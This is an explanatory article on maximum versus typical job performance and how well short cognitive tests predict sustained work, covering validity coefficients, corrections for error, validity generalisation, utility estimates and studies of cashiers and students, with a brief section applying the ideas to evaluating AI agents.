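# Maximum and typical performance, and how well short cognitive tests predict sustained work

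## What maximum and typical performance are, and how a test's predictions are scored

A supermarket cashier scans a full trolley faster when her manager times her and asks for her best than on an ordinary afternoon when nobody is timing her.

Industrial psychologists, who study people at work, call her speed under the stopwatch maximum performance and her speed on the ordinary afternoon typical performance. Maximum performance (some authors write "maximal") is performance over a short period when people know they are being evaluated and accept an instruction to do their best. Typical performance is average performance over an extended period of ordinary work, with no special evaluation or instruction. The difference matters to employers because they mostly choose people based on a few hours of tests and interviews, then rely on their typical performance for years.

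The terms began as a way of sorting tests. In 1949, and again in 1960, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided psychological tests into tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance. A test of maximum performance asks people to solve problems as well as they can. Most intelligence and ability tests are of this kind, and the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) uses "cognitive tests" to mean nearly the same thing. A test of typical performance looks for "not what the person can do but what he does", as Cronbach put it in a line quoted in Klehe and Latham's *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008). Tests of typical performance are mostly questionnaires about personality, interests or attitudes, and their questions rarely have a correct answer. Cronbach gave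 the example of an employer who wants an employee to stay courteous in her daily work, when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

Cronbach had distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to job performance itself, so that typical performance meant how people work day to day. This exposed a mismatch in ordinary hiring. An employer who picks cashiers by an ability test is using a measure of what people do at their best to predict how they will usually work.

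### Three conditions and three choices

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli gave three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they have accepted an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to keep their attention on the task. Each condition affects a different part of motivation, which the psychologist John Campbell had divided into three choices: whether to put effort into the task (direction), how much to put in (level), and whether to keep it up (persistence).

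Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), explain how the conditions limit the choices. A worker who knows that the boss is watching can hardly turn to something else without risking a reprimand, so awareness of evaluation determines the direction of effort. Accepting the instruction to do one's best determines the level. A short test ends before persistence becomes difficult, though it doesn't make anyone persist. On an ordinary afternoon, the worker has all three choices again. The cashier can chat, work at four-fifths of her speed, or start the shift briskly and slow down.

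The instruction works only if people accept it, and they don't always. Someone whose disability benefit depends on a poor score has a reason to hold back, so clinicians include short checks among the real tests to judge whether the person is trying. The Institute of Medicine calls these checks performance validity measures.

When the conditions do hold, everyone is trying hard, so people's scores differ mostly because their abilities differ. Over weeks of ordinary work, effort also varies from person to person, and ranking people by ability may give a different order from ranking them by effort. Suppose one cashier, Anna, can scan 25 items a minute and usually works at 70 percent of that speed, while another, Ben, can scan 20 and usually works at 95 percent. Anna is faster in a timed test, but over a month Ben averages 19 items a minute and Anna averages 17.5.

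If the theory is right, measures of ability should predict maximum performance better than typical performance. In a 1993 study of supermarket cashiers by DuBois and colleagues, general mental ability did so, but only slightly. Campbell himself doubted that motivation explained the whole difference between the two kinds of performance.

There is no fixed limit on how long a period of maximum performance can last. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli described a continuum from maximum to typical performance, so a situation is only more maximal or more typical than another. Researchers have therefore been free to choose periods of different lengths. Klehe and Anderson had students look up product prices on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes and measured both kinds of performance in that one sitting. Klehe and Latham followed students through the first term of a business degree and treated five days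 of it as the period of maximum performance. They knew that five days would make for a weaker contrast than a few minutes, but accepted this because a few minutes of behaviour give an observer very little to rate.

Sackett wrote in 2007 that a fair comparison of maximum and typical performance requires measuring both in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same point in time, with little error in either. Studies in real workplaces seldom meet all these conditions. A laboratory session comes closer to meeting them but can't show how anyone performs over months. Sackett called the work on the distinction his "biggest disappointment" because so few people had studied an idea he thought so useful.

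### Predictor, criterion and correlation

Researchers need two sets of numbers to measure how well a test forecasts work. The predictor is the test or other measure they use to make the forecast. The criterion is the later outcome they want to forecast, very often a supervisor's rating of how well each person does the job.

The criterion gets less scrutiny than it should. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), most studies assume that a criterion such as supervisors' ratings is free of error and look for predictors of it. The council was reporting on a laborious project that tried instead to build proper measures of performance in military jobs. An Air Force questionnaire on the job of jet engine mechanic had 559 questions about tasks alone. Some important tasks come up only in a crisis, and much troubleshooting happens in the mechanic's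 head, where observers can't see it. Results also depend on the state of the equipment and on what co-workers do. In the council's view, people have to define job performance before they can measure it.

Researchers usually collect the numbers in one of two ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and gather the criterion once those applicants have been at work for a while. In a concurrent study, they test people who already hold the job. Concurrent studies are quicker and far more common, making up about 80 percent of the studies in the meta-analyses (statistical summaries that pool many studies) that Sackett, Zhang and colleagues discussed in 2023.

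Either way, the result is a correlation between predictor and criterion, which psychologists call the validity coefficient and write as r. It ranges from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that the criterion has no straight-line relationship with test scores, and an r of 1 means that it rises with them in a perfectly straight line.

Most people have no feel for the values in between, so it helps to turn them into chances. Suppose that scores on the test and on the job both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and jointly so. Someone scores above the median on the test, that is, in the upper half. The chance that the same person is also in the upper half on the job is

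1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The psychologist Dunlap published this conversion in 1994. *CL*, an East Carolina University teaching note by the statistician Karl Wuensch, illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which had a correlation of .40 in Karl Pearson's 1896 data. That converts to a 63 percent chance that Joe's son is taller than average if Joe is. There is also a 63 percent chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son if Joe is taller than Sam.

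The formula has a geometric explanation. A person's job score can be treated as r times the test score plus a random part unrelated to the test, scaled so that test scores and job scores have the same spread. If everyone's test score is plotted against the random part, in equal units, people scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. Those in the upper half on the test fill one half of the plane, and those in the upper half on the job fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle whose cosine is r. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 90 degrees plus arcsin(r). Dividing the wedge's angle by 180 degrees gives the formula for the chance that someone in the upper half on the test is also in the upper half on the job. When r is zero, the wedge is a right angle and the chance is 50 percent.

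Three estimates of r recur in the dispute over cognitive tests. Each estimates how well general cognitive ability, meaning what different cognitive tests measure in common, predicts job performance. Schmidt and Hunter put it at .51 in 1998. Sackett, the same Sackett as in 1988, and his co-authors put it at .31 in 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis that used only studies from this century, put it at .22. Suppose an employer tests 200 people and hires the 100 with the highest scores. If the employer picked 100 at random instead, about 50 of them would be in the upper half of the 200 for job performance. Hiring by test score raises that number to about 57 if r is .22, 60 if it is .31, and 67 if it is .51.

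Those numbers are modest, and whether a test is worth its cost depends a good deal on how many people the employer hires. Ten extra good workers per hundred is a real gain for an army or a supermarket chain, but a shop that hires one assistant would hardly notice the difference between a 60 percent and a 50 percent chance of hiring a good one.

A correlation also stays the same when everyone's performance changes by the same amount or in the same proportion. If every cashier worked exactly a fifth slower on ordinary afternoons than under the stopwatch, the two speeds would correlate perfectly. But a manager who used the stopwatch figures as forecasts would overestimate every cashier's speed by a quarter. So a high validity coefficient supports a ranking of people, but isn't enough by itself to predict how much work they will get done.

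### Errors in the scores, and missing people

Both sets of numbers contain error. A candidate guesses luckily or sleeps badly before the test, and two supervisors who know the same cashier give her different ratings. Reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in its scores that is not measurement error, so a value of 1 means no error and 0 means nothing else. (The longer phrase is worth keeping, because engineers also talk about the reliability of AI systems and mean how dependably a system succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions.)

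Random error in either measure drags the observed correlation towards zero, since noise in a rating has no connection with anything on the test. If researchers know the reliability of both measures, they can estimate what the correlation would have been without the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the criterion)

In an invented example, a test has a reliability of .80, supervisors' ratings have a reliability of .45, and the observed correlation between test scores and ratings is .24. The product of the two reliabilities is .36, and its square root is .60. Dividing .24 by .60 gives an estimated correlation of .40 between what the test is meant to measure and how well people really do the job.

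But an employer has to choose people with the actual test, including its errors. Personnel psychologists therefore usually correct for error in the criterion but not in the test, which in the example means dividing .24 by the square root of .45 to get .36. The estimates of .51, .31 and .22 are corrected this way. The chances of 67, 60 and 57 percent therefore refer to job performance as an error-free rating would measure it. The test would predict supervisors' actual ratings less accurately.

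The correction depends on getting the reliability right, and researchers can estimate reliability in several ways. They can give the same test twice, compare two forms of it, compare independent judges, or check whether the items within one test agree with each other. The Institute of Medicine warns that conclusions from these estimates are not interchangeable. In the invented example, suppose a researcher had put the reliability of the ratings at .80 instead of .45, perhaps because each supervisor's answers agreed well with one another even where two supervisors disagreed. The corrected figure would then be .27 instead of .36.

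The other common adjustment corrects for range restriction, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the field's American professional society. Range restriction means that test scores vary less in the group researchers studied than in the group an employer will test, which usually lowers the observed correlation. For example, a firm that hires only its top scorers can't observe how the low scorers would have performed. A standard formula estimates the correlation in the full group, but it requires an estimate of how much narrower the spread was. Sackett and colleagues argue that for decades researchers took these figures from predictive studies and wrongly applied them to concurrent studies. The uncorrected validity coefficient is called the observed validity. Correcting it for errors in the criterion and, where appropriate, for range restriction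 gives the operational validity.

### From employees to agents

Developers and buyers of AI systems now face a version of the employer's problem. An agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that works on a task by repeatedly using tools. It might search a company's files, change a program, run the program to see whether the change worked, and try again. A long run is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task with many dependent steps, where an early mistake can spoil later work. Long runs take time and money to stage and grade. A short diagnostic takes much less of both. It is a brief test of a model, usually with one question and one answer per item, meant to predict performance on longer tasks.

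When a brief test is used to predict how well a model will do over hours of work, the test score is what personnel selection researchers call the predictor, and success at the longer work is the criterion. Researchers can calculate the correlation between the two, called the validity coefficient, across models as they do across employees. The same concerns apply about noisy scores and samples that contain only the strongest candidates. A buyer choosing between two models needs the test to rank them correctly, but someone who wants to leave one model working overnight needs to know how often it will finish the job, which can't be determined from even a perfect correlation.

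## The case that short cognitive tests forecast performance in most jobs

For about fifty years, most industrial psychologists believed that nobody could know whether a test would help a firm choose its clerks without trying it in that firm, because studies of the same test in the same kind of job kept giving different results. For example, an arithmetic test might correlate .45 with supervisors' ratings at one insurance office and .10 at another. Psychologists had noticed such disagreements by the 1920s, as Schmidt and Hunter (1998) recount in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. Over the next two decades they came to believe that jobs with the same title must differ in ways too subtle for any job analyst to detect, a belief they called situational specificity. The psychologist Edwin Ghiselli, who collected hundreds of these studies, concluded that an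 employer shouldn't use any test without first studying it in the exact setting where the employer meant to use it.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, two American psychologists, argued from 1977 that most of the disagreement was luck. The studies were small. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, cite a count of more than 1,500 of them with an average of 68 workers each, and with so few people a correlation depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample. The standard error measures how far a sample's correlation typically falls from the true one for this reason alone. For a true correlation r and a sample of N people, it is roughly

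(1 − r²) / √(N − 1)

With 68 workers and a true correlation of .30, the standard error is .91 divided by 8.19, or about .11. Even if the test worked equally well everywhere, nineteen in twenty such studies would find a correlation between .08 and .52. Chance alone might therefore explain the difference between the two insurance offices' results.

Significance tests made the confusion worse. In a study of 68 workers, a correlation must reach about .24 to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation is .30, about three studies in ten will fall short, and a psychologist who ran one of them might well have told the firm that the test didn't work there. Hunter and Hunter give a more extreme example, a selection method with a true correlation of .11 in every firm. Studies of 68 people would produce correlations from −.25 to .47, and only 14 percent would be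 significant. Anyone who took those results at face value would look for a reason the method worked in some firms and not in others, and with few enough studies might find one that fit by chance.

### Validity generalisation

Schmidt and Hunter's remedy was to pool the studies. They averaged the validity coefficients, calculated the variance that sampling error alone would produce, and subtracted it from the observed variance. They also allowed for differences between studies in criterion reliability and range restriction. If little variance remained, an employer could rely on the average without running its own study. Psychologists call this method validity generalisation. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe it as a kind of meta-analysis for finding out whether a test predicts job performance regardless of the setting.

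The largest body of evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of 12 short tests that the US Employment Service used for decades. Hunter analysed 515 studies of it. A National Research Council committee later re-examined these and added 264 newer ones, and *GATB Validities*, published by the National Academies Press, reports the results. In the older studies, the observed correlations between cognitive scores and later success averaged .25, with a standard deviation of .15. Since the average sample had about 75 people, sampling error alone would have produced a standard deviation of about .11, or a little over half of the variance. Some of the rest must reflect real differences, because the studies covered many kinds of job and some used success in training as the outcome.

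If Schmidt and Hunter were right, correlations from larger samples should agree more closely, and they did. Across all the studies the committee analysed, 52 percent of the correlations lay between .11 and .30, compared with 85 percent among the 33 studies with more than 300 people.

Schmidt and Hunter also argued that if differences between workplaces caused the disagreement between studies, as was once believed, repeated studies in one workplace should agree. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, describe two investigations in which small studies in a single setting disagreed about as much as studies in different settings usually do, and sampling error was enough to explain all of that disagreement.

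Most psychologists accept that a cognitive test will have some useful validity in a new workplace. Schmidt and colleagues tried to show further that validity for a given job doesn't vary between workplaces at all. They refined their formulas, which raised the share of variance that statistical errors could explain from 70 to 82 percent. They then listed six more sources of error that they couldn't correct for, such as typing mistakes in old reports, and inferred that the true variation was close to zero. That inference is plausible, but it attributes the remaining variance to causes that nobody measured. Sackett and colleagues still find considerable variation between settings for every kind of test. Even so, Sackett considers the 1977 paper the most influential published in his field during his career of more than 40 years.

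### The jobs behind the figure of .51

By pooling studies, psychologists could compare different ways of choosing employees. Schmidt and Hunter compared 19 of them in a 1998 article. General cognitive ability had a validity of .51, the same as structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers. Work samples, in which the candidate performs part of the job, were slightly higher at .54. Years of education had a validity of only .10, and handwriting analysis, at .02, was about as good as hiring at random.

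Schmidt and Hunter nevertheless treated the cognitive test as the main measure and asked how much each of the others would add to it, because it is cheap and an employer can give it to any applicant for any job. A firm can't give a welding test to someone who has never welded, and a good structured interview takes time to prepare and conduct. An integrity test, which asks about honesty and dependability, added more than a work sample did, although its own validity was only .41. Integrity scores are unrelated to ability scores, so they add new information, whereas people who do well on work samples also tend to do well on ability tests. Cognitive and integrity tests together had a validity of .65. Supporters of this position accept that other things matter besides ability. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) claims that general mental ability predicts performance better than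 any other ability or trait, and better than job experience.

The figure of .51 comes from Hunter's analysis of the Employment Service studies, which covered more than 32,000 workers, and applies only to jobs of medium complexity. These include skilled manual work and mid-level office work, and they made up 62 percent of jobs in the American economy. For all jobs together, Hunter and Hunter give an average of .45. Their better-known figure of .53 is for cognitive tests combined with tests of physical coordination. All three figures are operational validities and reflect large corrections. The observed correlation with job performance in medium-complexity jobs was about .27. Sackett and colleagues later disputed those corrections.

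Hunter tried six ways of classifying jobs and found that complexity, roughly how much a job requires people to analyse and combine information, mattered most. Cognitive tests predicted performance better in more complex jobs. Their validity was .58 for professional and managerial jobs, .56 for complex technical jobs, .51 for the middle group, .40 for semi-skilled jobs and .23 for unskilled jobs. Hunter found a similar pattern when he reanalysed Ghiselli's collection, with validities of .53 for managers and .27 for sales clerks, the group closest to the supermarket cashiers. Tests of coordination showed roughly the opposite trend, and for drivers their validity was .44, compared with .28 for cognitive tests.

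This gradient is weaker in the newer studies. In the older set, the observed correlation between cognitive scores and job performance was .31 for complex technical work (set-up and precision jobs) and .20 for jobs that mainly involve copying and comparing. In the newer set, the correlations were .15 and .18. The committee checked whether the newer studies had used different criteria or covered different kinds of jobs, and neither explained the drop. It could not examine how researchers had chosen the newer samples, because no written reports were available.

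Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, also found that validity rises with job complexity, with validities slightly below Hunter's. But they worked from technical reports on the same battery, so they probably reanalysed much of Hunter's evidence. Complexity very likely matters to some degree, but the exact steps from .23 to .58 rest heavily on studies from the 1940s to the 1970s.

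### From ability to knowledge to performance

Schmidt and Hunter argue that a short test of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning predicts how well someone handles insurance claims a year later, even though it contains nothing about insurance, because it measures how fast people learn.

Suppose two clerks start on the same day and get the same training, but one remembers more of it. Over the following months they see similar claims, and she works out sooner which ones need a second signature and which garages pad their bills. After a year she knows more about the job than the other clerk, so she makes fewer mistakes and asks her supervisor fewer questions. In this account, her cognitive ability helped her mostly while she was learning the job, though it still helps a little when a claim is unlike any she has seen.

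Results from training support the idea that ability speeds learning. Schmidt and Hunter report a validity of .56 for predicting how much people learn in training programmes, with little difference between simple and complex jobs. Faster learning would also explain why tests predict performance better in more complex jobs. If fast learners have an advantage in every job, it will matter most where there is a lot to learn, and in an unskilled job they may have nothing more to learn after a week.

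The researchers used path analysis to estimate how much of ability's effect on performance passes through job knowledge. They drew a diagram with an arrow for each proposed cause, then estimated each arrow's strength from the correlations among the variables. The effect along a chain of arrows is the product of their strengths. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reports a correlation of .80 between ability and job knowledge in civilian jobs, and also .80 between job knowledge and performance. If ability worked only through knowledge, its correlation with performance should be about .80 × .80, or .64. A higher correlation would suggest that ability also helps directly. In their 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the direct effect at about a fifth of the indirect effect for ordinary employees and about half of it for supervisors.

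Experience seems to work in much the same way. In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) applied path analysis to four studies with a total of 1,474 people. Experience raised performance mainly by adding to what people knew, and the benefit levelled off after about five years, when there was little left to learn.

The chain fit slightly less well in a group of 570 soldiers with supervisory duties. According to *The Role of Early Supervisory Experience in Supervisor Performance*, the model fit best with an added path from ability to experience, perhaps because the army gives more able soldiers more chances to supervise. Experience also improved the soldiers' proficiency more than their knowledge, so a knowledge test may miss some of what supervisors learn.

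More generally, path analysis can't establish which variable causes which, because the researcher decides that before the calculation begins. Knowledge and performance may also share a cause. A clerk who cares about the job may study harder for it and also do it better, so the two would correlate even if knowledge contributed little to performance. Schmidt and Hunter themselves report that conscientious employees acquire more job knowledge than equally able colleagues.

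There are also doubts about the measurements. Ability and knowledge tests are both usually written, so people who are good at written tests will do well on both. The National Research Council committee raised the same concern about training grades. Elsewhere, Schmidt and Hunter use a correlation of .48 between ability and job knowledge scores, without correcting for errors in either test, which is well below .80. Hunter's strongest results also come from work samples, which measure something close to maximum performance, where ability should predict best anyway.

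The mechanism is still plausible. It is very likely that fast learners end up knowing more and that knowing the job helps people do it. It is uncertain how much of the correlation each step explains.

### What a modest correlation is worth

A correlation of .51 sounds unimpressive to anyone hoping for an accurate forecast, and .31 sounds worse. Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1979) trace a long argument over how to read such numbers. The oldest measure, the index of forecasting efficiency, gives the proportion by which a test reduces the typical error in predicting one person's performance:

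1 − √(1 − r²)

A correlation of .51 between test scores and job performance reduces the standard error of prediction by 14 percent, and a correlation of .31 reduces it by 5 percent. By this standard, a cognitive test is barely useful.

But an employer who hires hundreds of people only needs them to do better, on average, than the group it would have hired otherwise. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the average applicant will, on average, perform r standard deviations above average on the job. Converting that into money gives the utility formula, which goes back to the psychologist Hubert Brogden's work in 1949:

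gain per hire = r × SDy × mean standardised test score of those hired

SDy is the money value of one standard deviation of performance over a year. It is the difference in value between the output of an average worker and that of a worker at the 84th percentile. The mean standardised score measures how selective the employer was, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

Suppose a firm hires the top fifth of its applicants and SDy is $20,000. If test scores follow the normal curve, those hired will average 1.40 standard deviations above the applicant mean. At r = .51 the yearly gain per hire is .51 × $20,000 × 1.40, or about $14,300. At r = .31 it is about $8,700. Even at r = .31, a firm that hires 100 people would gain about $870,000 a year from a few hours of testing.

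The gain is reliable only over many hires, because luck averages out. At r = .31, the worth of a single hire varies around the expected gain with a standard deviation of about $19,000, and the new person has roughly a one in three chance of turning out worse than the average applicant. For the average of 100 hires, the standard deviation falls to about $1,900, and the firm can be nearly certain of a gain.

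Hunter and Hunter cite two estimates based on the same arithmetic. The Philadelphia police would lose more than $170 million over ten years if they stopped using their cognitive test. The figure for the whole American economy was at least $80 billion a year in 1980. That is less than the sum of individual employers' gains, because when one firm hires an able person, other firms can't.

These totals compare testing with random hiring, which Hunter and Hunter admit employers rarely if ever use. A fairer comparison uses the difference in validity between the new method and the old. In the 1998 figures, an unstructured interview has a validity of .38. If the firm in the example replaced such interviews with a cognitive test at .51, it would gain about $3,600 per hire instead of $14,300. The dollar figures also leave out who gets turned away, and Hunter and Hunter acknowledge that hiring by ability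 scores adversely affects minority groups.

SDy is the least certain number in the formula. A supermarket can count the items a cashier scans, but it must still decide what a faster queue is worth. For a claims clerk or a manager, someone has to put a money value on a year of varied work. Schmidt and Hunter say that SDy is at least 40 percent of the average salary, so $20,000 would be a cautious figure for a job that pays $50,000. Improving the test doesn't make that estimate more accurate. Because the formula multiplies its terms, lowering SDy from $20,000 to about $12,000 reduces the gain by as much as lowering r from .51 to .31.

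## The case that short tests show what people can do, not what they will do

The utility formula multiplies a test's validity by SDy, the money value of differences in performance over a year. That money comes from everyday work, so both numbers should describe typical performance. If either is measured when people are at their best, the estimated gain from testing will be biased. The management researcher John Boudreau gave this warning in 1991, and Klehe and Anderson repeat it.

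Some psychologists think the same mismatch helps explain why selection tests don't predict job performance better. Campbell suggested that employers predict everyday work poorly partly because they hire people on tests of maximum performance. Klehe and Latham report that Robert Guion attributed the weak predictions partly to the low correlation between people's best and usual performance, even on the same task.

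How well a cognitive test predicts ordinary work depends heavily on how closely people's best and ordinary performance agree. Suppose the test correlates .60 with best performance, and best performance correlates .40 with ordinary performance. If ability affects ordinary work only by raising what people can do at their best, the two correlations multiply, as in path analysis, and the test will correlate .24 with ordinary work. Even a perfect test of what people can do would correlate only .40 with it.

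### The supermarket cashiers

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli were apparently the first to measure both maximum and typical performance, in their 1988 study of cashiers from 12 supermarket chains. Xu (2010) gives the details in *Predicting Top Performance*, a thesis on sushi chefs. The researchers studied one sample of 635 newly hired cashiers and another of 735 established ones. They measured typical performance using four weeks of daily records of each cashier's speed and accuracy in processing items, and maximum performance using a short job sample test that met their three conditions.

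Speed in the test and speed in the daily records correlated .14 among the new hires and .32 among the established cashiers. For accuracy, the correlations were .11 and .17. By the conversion given earlier, a new hire in the faster half on the test had about a 54 percent chance of being in the faster half at work, compared with 50 percent if the test predicted nothing. For an established cashier, the chance was about 60 percent.

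Xu reports that both measures were highly reliable, so measurement error can't explain much of this. Even if each had a reliability of only .80, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlations from .32 to .40 and from .14 to about .18.

The study is strong evidence that a timed test is a poor guide to recorded speed, but weaker evidence that differences in cashiers' effort are the reason. Speed on an ordinary day probably also depends on how long the queue is, what customers buy and how often a payment fails. Four weeks of records will average out some of this, but not if one cashier always works the quiet morning shift.

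Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli also compared both measures with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings matched the timed test significantly more closely than they matched the daily records. Klehe and Anderson find this unsurprising because people have good reason to speed up when a supervisor checks on them, so the supervisor mostly sees something near maximum performance. Co-workers, who are there all day, may be better able to judge typical performance.

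Studies of cognitive tests usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings. If those ratings reflect maximum performance more than typical performance in other jobs, as they did in supermarkets, published validities probably overstate how well the tests predict ordinary work, though a study of one job can't show by how much.

The theory would also explain why Hunter (1986) found, in about a dozen studies, that cognitive tests predicted performance on work samples much better than they predicted supervisors' ratings. But work samples are more objective than supervisors' ratings, so the ratings may have correlated less with ability simply because they contained more error.

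In 1993 DuBois and colleagues studied the cashiers again, using tests of abilities such as arithmetic, perception and memory. Klehe and Anderson report that the tests predicted maximum performance slightly better than typical performance, as mentioned earlier. Xu writes that ability correlated significantly with maximum performance but not with typical performance, which sounds like a much bigger difference. Both descriptions can be accurate. In a sample of 200 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about .14 to be significant, so .16 would be significant and .12 would not, even though they are almost the same. The result fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

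DuBois and colleagues also proposed a more practical definition of maximum performance, as the level people reach when the job is most demanding. Xu gives the example of Canadian accountants, whose firms depend on them between February and April, when tax returns are due. Such an employer may care more about maximum than typical performance, and a short, demanding test might suit it well.

### Five minutes with someone watching

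Klehe and Anderson studied the question in a laboratory, because too much varies between supermarkets to show why the two kinds of performance differ. They asked psychology students to imagine working for a computer hardware retailer and to look up prices on two competitors' websites. The list had 103 products, more than anyone had finished in a trial run. The researchers blocked the quick-search function, so the students had to click through catalogues and tell apart monitors whose names differed by a single letter. The students worked alone, on a computer with games and almost unrestricted internet access, while software recorded every action.

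After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left. Students who asked learned only that the experimenter was checking how they were doing. The experimenter never told them to try harder, but it was obvious enough that someone was evaluating them. Those five minutes served as the period of maximum performance, and the time before and after as two periods of typical performance.

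Of the 150 students who started, eight walked out because the work was too tiring or too boring, though this meant giving up their reward. Technical problems spoiled the data of four more, leaving 138.

The table gives the averages for each period, then the correlations between several measures and the number of correct prices a student found per minute.

| | First unobserved period | Five minutes observed | Later unobserved period |
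|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of output with score on a knowledge test | .33 | .50 | .25 |
| Correlation of output with efficiency of search | .45 | .60 | .40 |
| Correlation of output with time on task | .59 | .41 | .55 |
| Correlation of output with clicks per minute | .41 | .21 | .44 |
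| Correlation of output with interest in the task | .36 | .23 | .39 |

The students worked harder when someone was watching, and they found about a quarter more correct prices per minute than in the later unobserved period. Time on task was about 1.0 standard deviations higher under observation than in that later period, and output was about 0.4 higher. (These figures come from the article's means and standard deviations. The article's own values of d, the usual symbol for such differences, run as high as 10.90, so they can't be standardised differences.) A weakness of the design is that every student went through the periods in the same order. But tiredness or practice would push effort steadily in one direction, whereas time on task rose and then fell.

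The correlations of ability and effort with output changed much as the theory predicts. Before the search began, the students took a 13-question test on computer hardware and on how websites organise information. Scores on the test correlated .50 with output under observation and .25 in the later unobserved period. Measures of effort correlated less with output under observation than at other times.

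The result for knowledge is more trustworthy than the one for effort because the researchers measured knowledge with a separate test. They calculated effort and output from the same recorded activity, and a student who is playing a game can't also be finding prices, so the two would correlate to some extent anyway. The eight students who left may have been among the least motivated, in which case the experiment understates how much people's effort varies on a dull task.

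The students searched less efficiently, however, while the experimenter watched, averaging 1.20 on a measure of efficiency, compared with 1.37 afterwards. An efficient searcher looked up the same product at the other retailer, or stayed on a page and found other products of the same kind, instead of jumping from printers at one shop to monitors at the other. Klehe and Anderson suspect that the experimenter's presence distracted some students or made them anxious. In another experiment, Klehe and colleagues found that observation can hinder people on a task they find difficult or haven't yet learned. Under those conditions, a period of "maximum performance" may not show the most that someone can do.

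People are especially likely to slacken on a tedious search for prices when left alone. Klehe and Anderson accept that a group of hardware enthusiasts might show a smaller difference, or even the reverse. Five minutes would also be far too short for a job like solving complex puzzles, where a single attempt can take longer.

### How much of the difference is measurement error

The 138 students' output in the observed five minutes correlated .49 with their output in the later unobserved period. Some of this apparently large gap between what people can do and what they will do is noise. The average student found only about four correct prices in the observed period, or 0.87 a minute, so one confusing product name could move someone well down the ranking.

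Klehe and Anderson report reliabilities of .69 for output in the observed period and .67 for the later one. The correction for unreliability, applied to both measures, gives

.49 / √(.69 × .67) = .49 / .68 = .72

So error-free measures of the two would correlate at about .72. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which here rises from 24 percent to 52 percent. On this estimate, measurement error accounts for more than a third of the variance that the two measures appear not to share.

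Output in the first unobserved period had a reliability of .75 and correlated .65 with output under observation, which the same correction raises to a more surprising .90. So for the first three-quarters of an hour, the students ranked in nearly the same order whether or not anyone was watching. Their rankings diverged more after the experimenter had gone, when some were presumably getting tired of the task and others weren't.

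These corrected figures are probably a little too high. The correction raises the correlation between output in the two unobserved periods from .73 to 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. This probably happened because the researchers judged reliability by how well different parts of the same period agreed with each other. If a student really slowed down halfway through a period, this method counts the change as error and makes the measure look less reliable than it was. The true correlation between the observed period and the later one is therefore probably between .49 and .72.

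Error doesn't explain why knowledge correlated twice as strongly with output in one period as in the other, however. Output was about equally reliable in the observed and later periods, so error would weaken both correlations by about the same proportion.

### Other jobs

In *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, a meta-analysis of the available research, Beus and Whitman (2012) estimated a correlation of .42 between the two. This falls between the very different results from a laboratory session and a set of supermarkets. At that correlation, someone whose maximum performance is in the upper half would have about a 64 percent chance of being in the upper half in ordinary work.

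The relationship varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. The effect of setting is consistent with the correlations of .49 and .65 in the laboratory and .11 to .32 in the supermarkets. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that .42 applies to every job.

Beus and Whitman also tested three time-related moderators, and none made a meaningful difference. If full effort is hard to keep up, a test lasting a few minutes should agree less with a month's work than a two-day test does. The null result counts against this but doesn't settle it, because studies with short and long periods also differ in their tasks, their measures and how openly participants were evaluated, which could hide an effect of time.

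The meta-analysis supports the theory on ability, which was more strongly related to maximum performance than to typical performance. But openness to experience, a personality trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, was also more strongly related to maximum performance. An earlier study of Singaporean military recruits had found the same for leadership. Cronbach had classed personality questionnaires as tests of typical performance, but the traits they measure don't necessarily predict typical performance best.

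Individual studies mostly agree about ability. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (Witt and Spitzmüller, 2007) studied 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees. General mental ability was related to their maximum but not their typical performance. Programming is much more complex than scanning groceries or looking up prices, so the pattern isn't confined to routine work.

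Klehe and Latham designed their study of business students to meet Sackett's conditions for a fair comparison. Fellow students rated 167 people on the same 13 kinds of teamwork, such as coordinating upcoming work with the rest of the group, once for a five-day period of maximum performance and once for typical performance. Measures of teamwork knowledge and skill predicted both. Motivation, assessed in interviews, predicted only typical performance. The researchers had interview data for only 79 of the students, partly because the attacks of September 11, 2001, interrupted the interviews. Ability and motivation correlated .44, so the two are less separate than the theory suggests. Students who know how to work in a team may well be more willing to do so.

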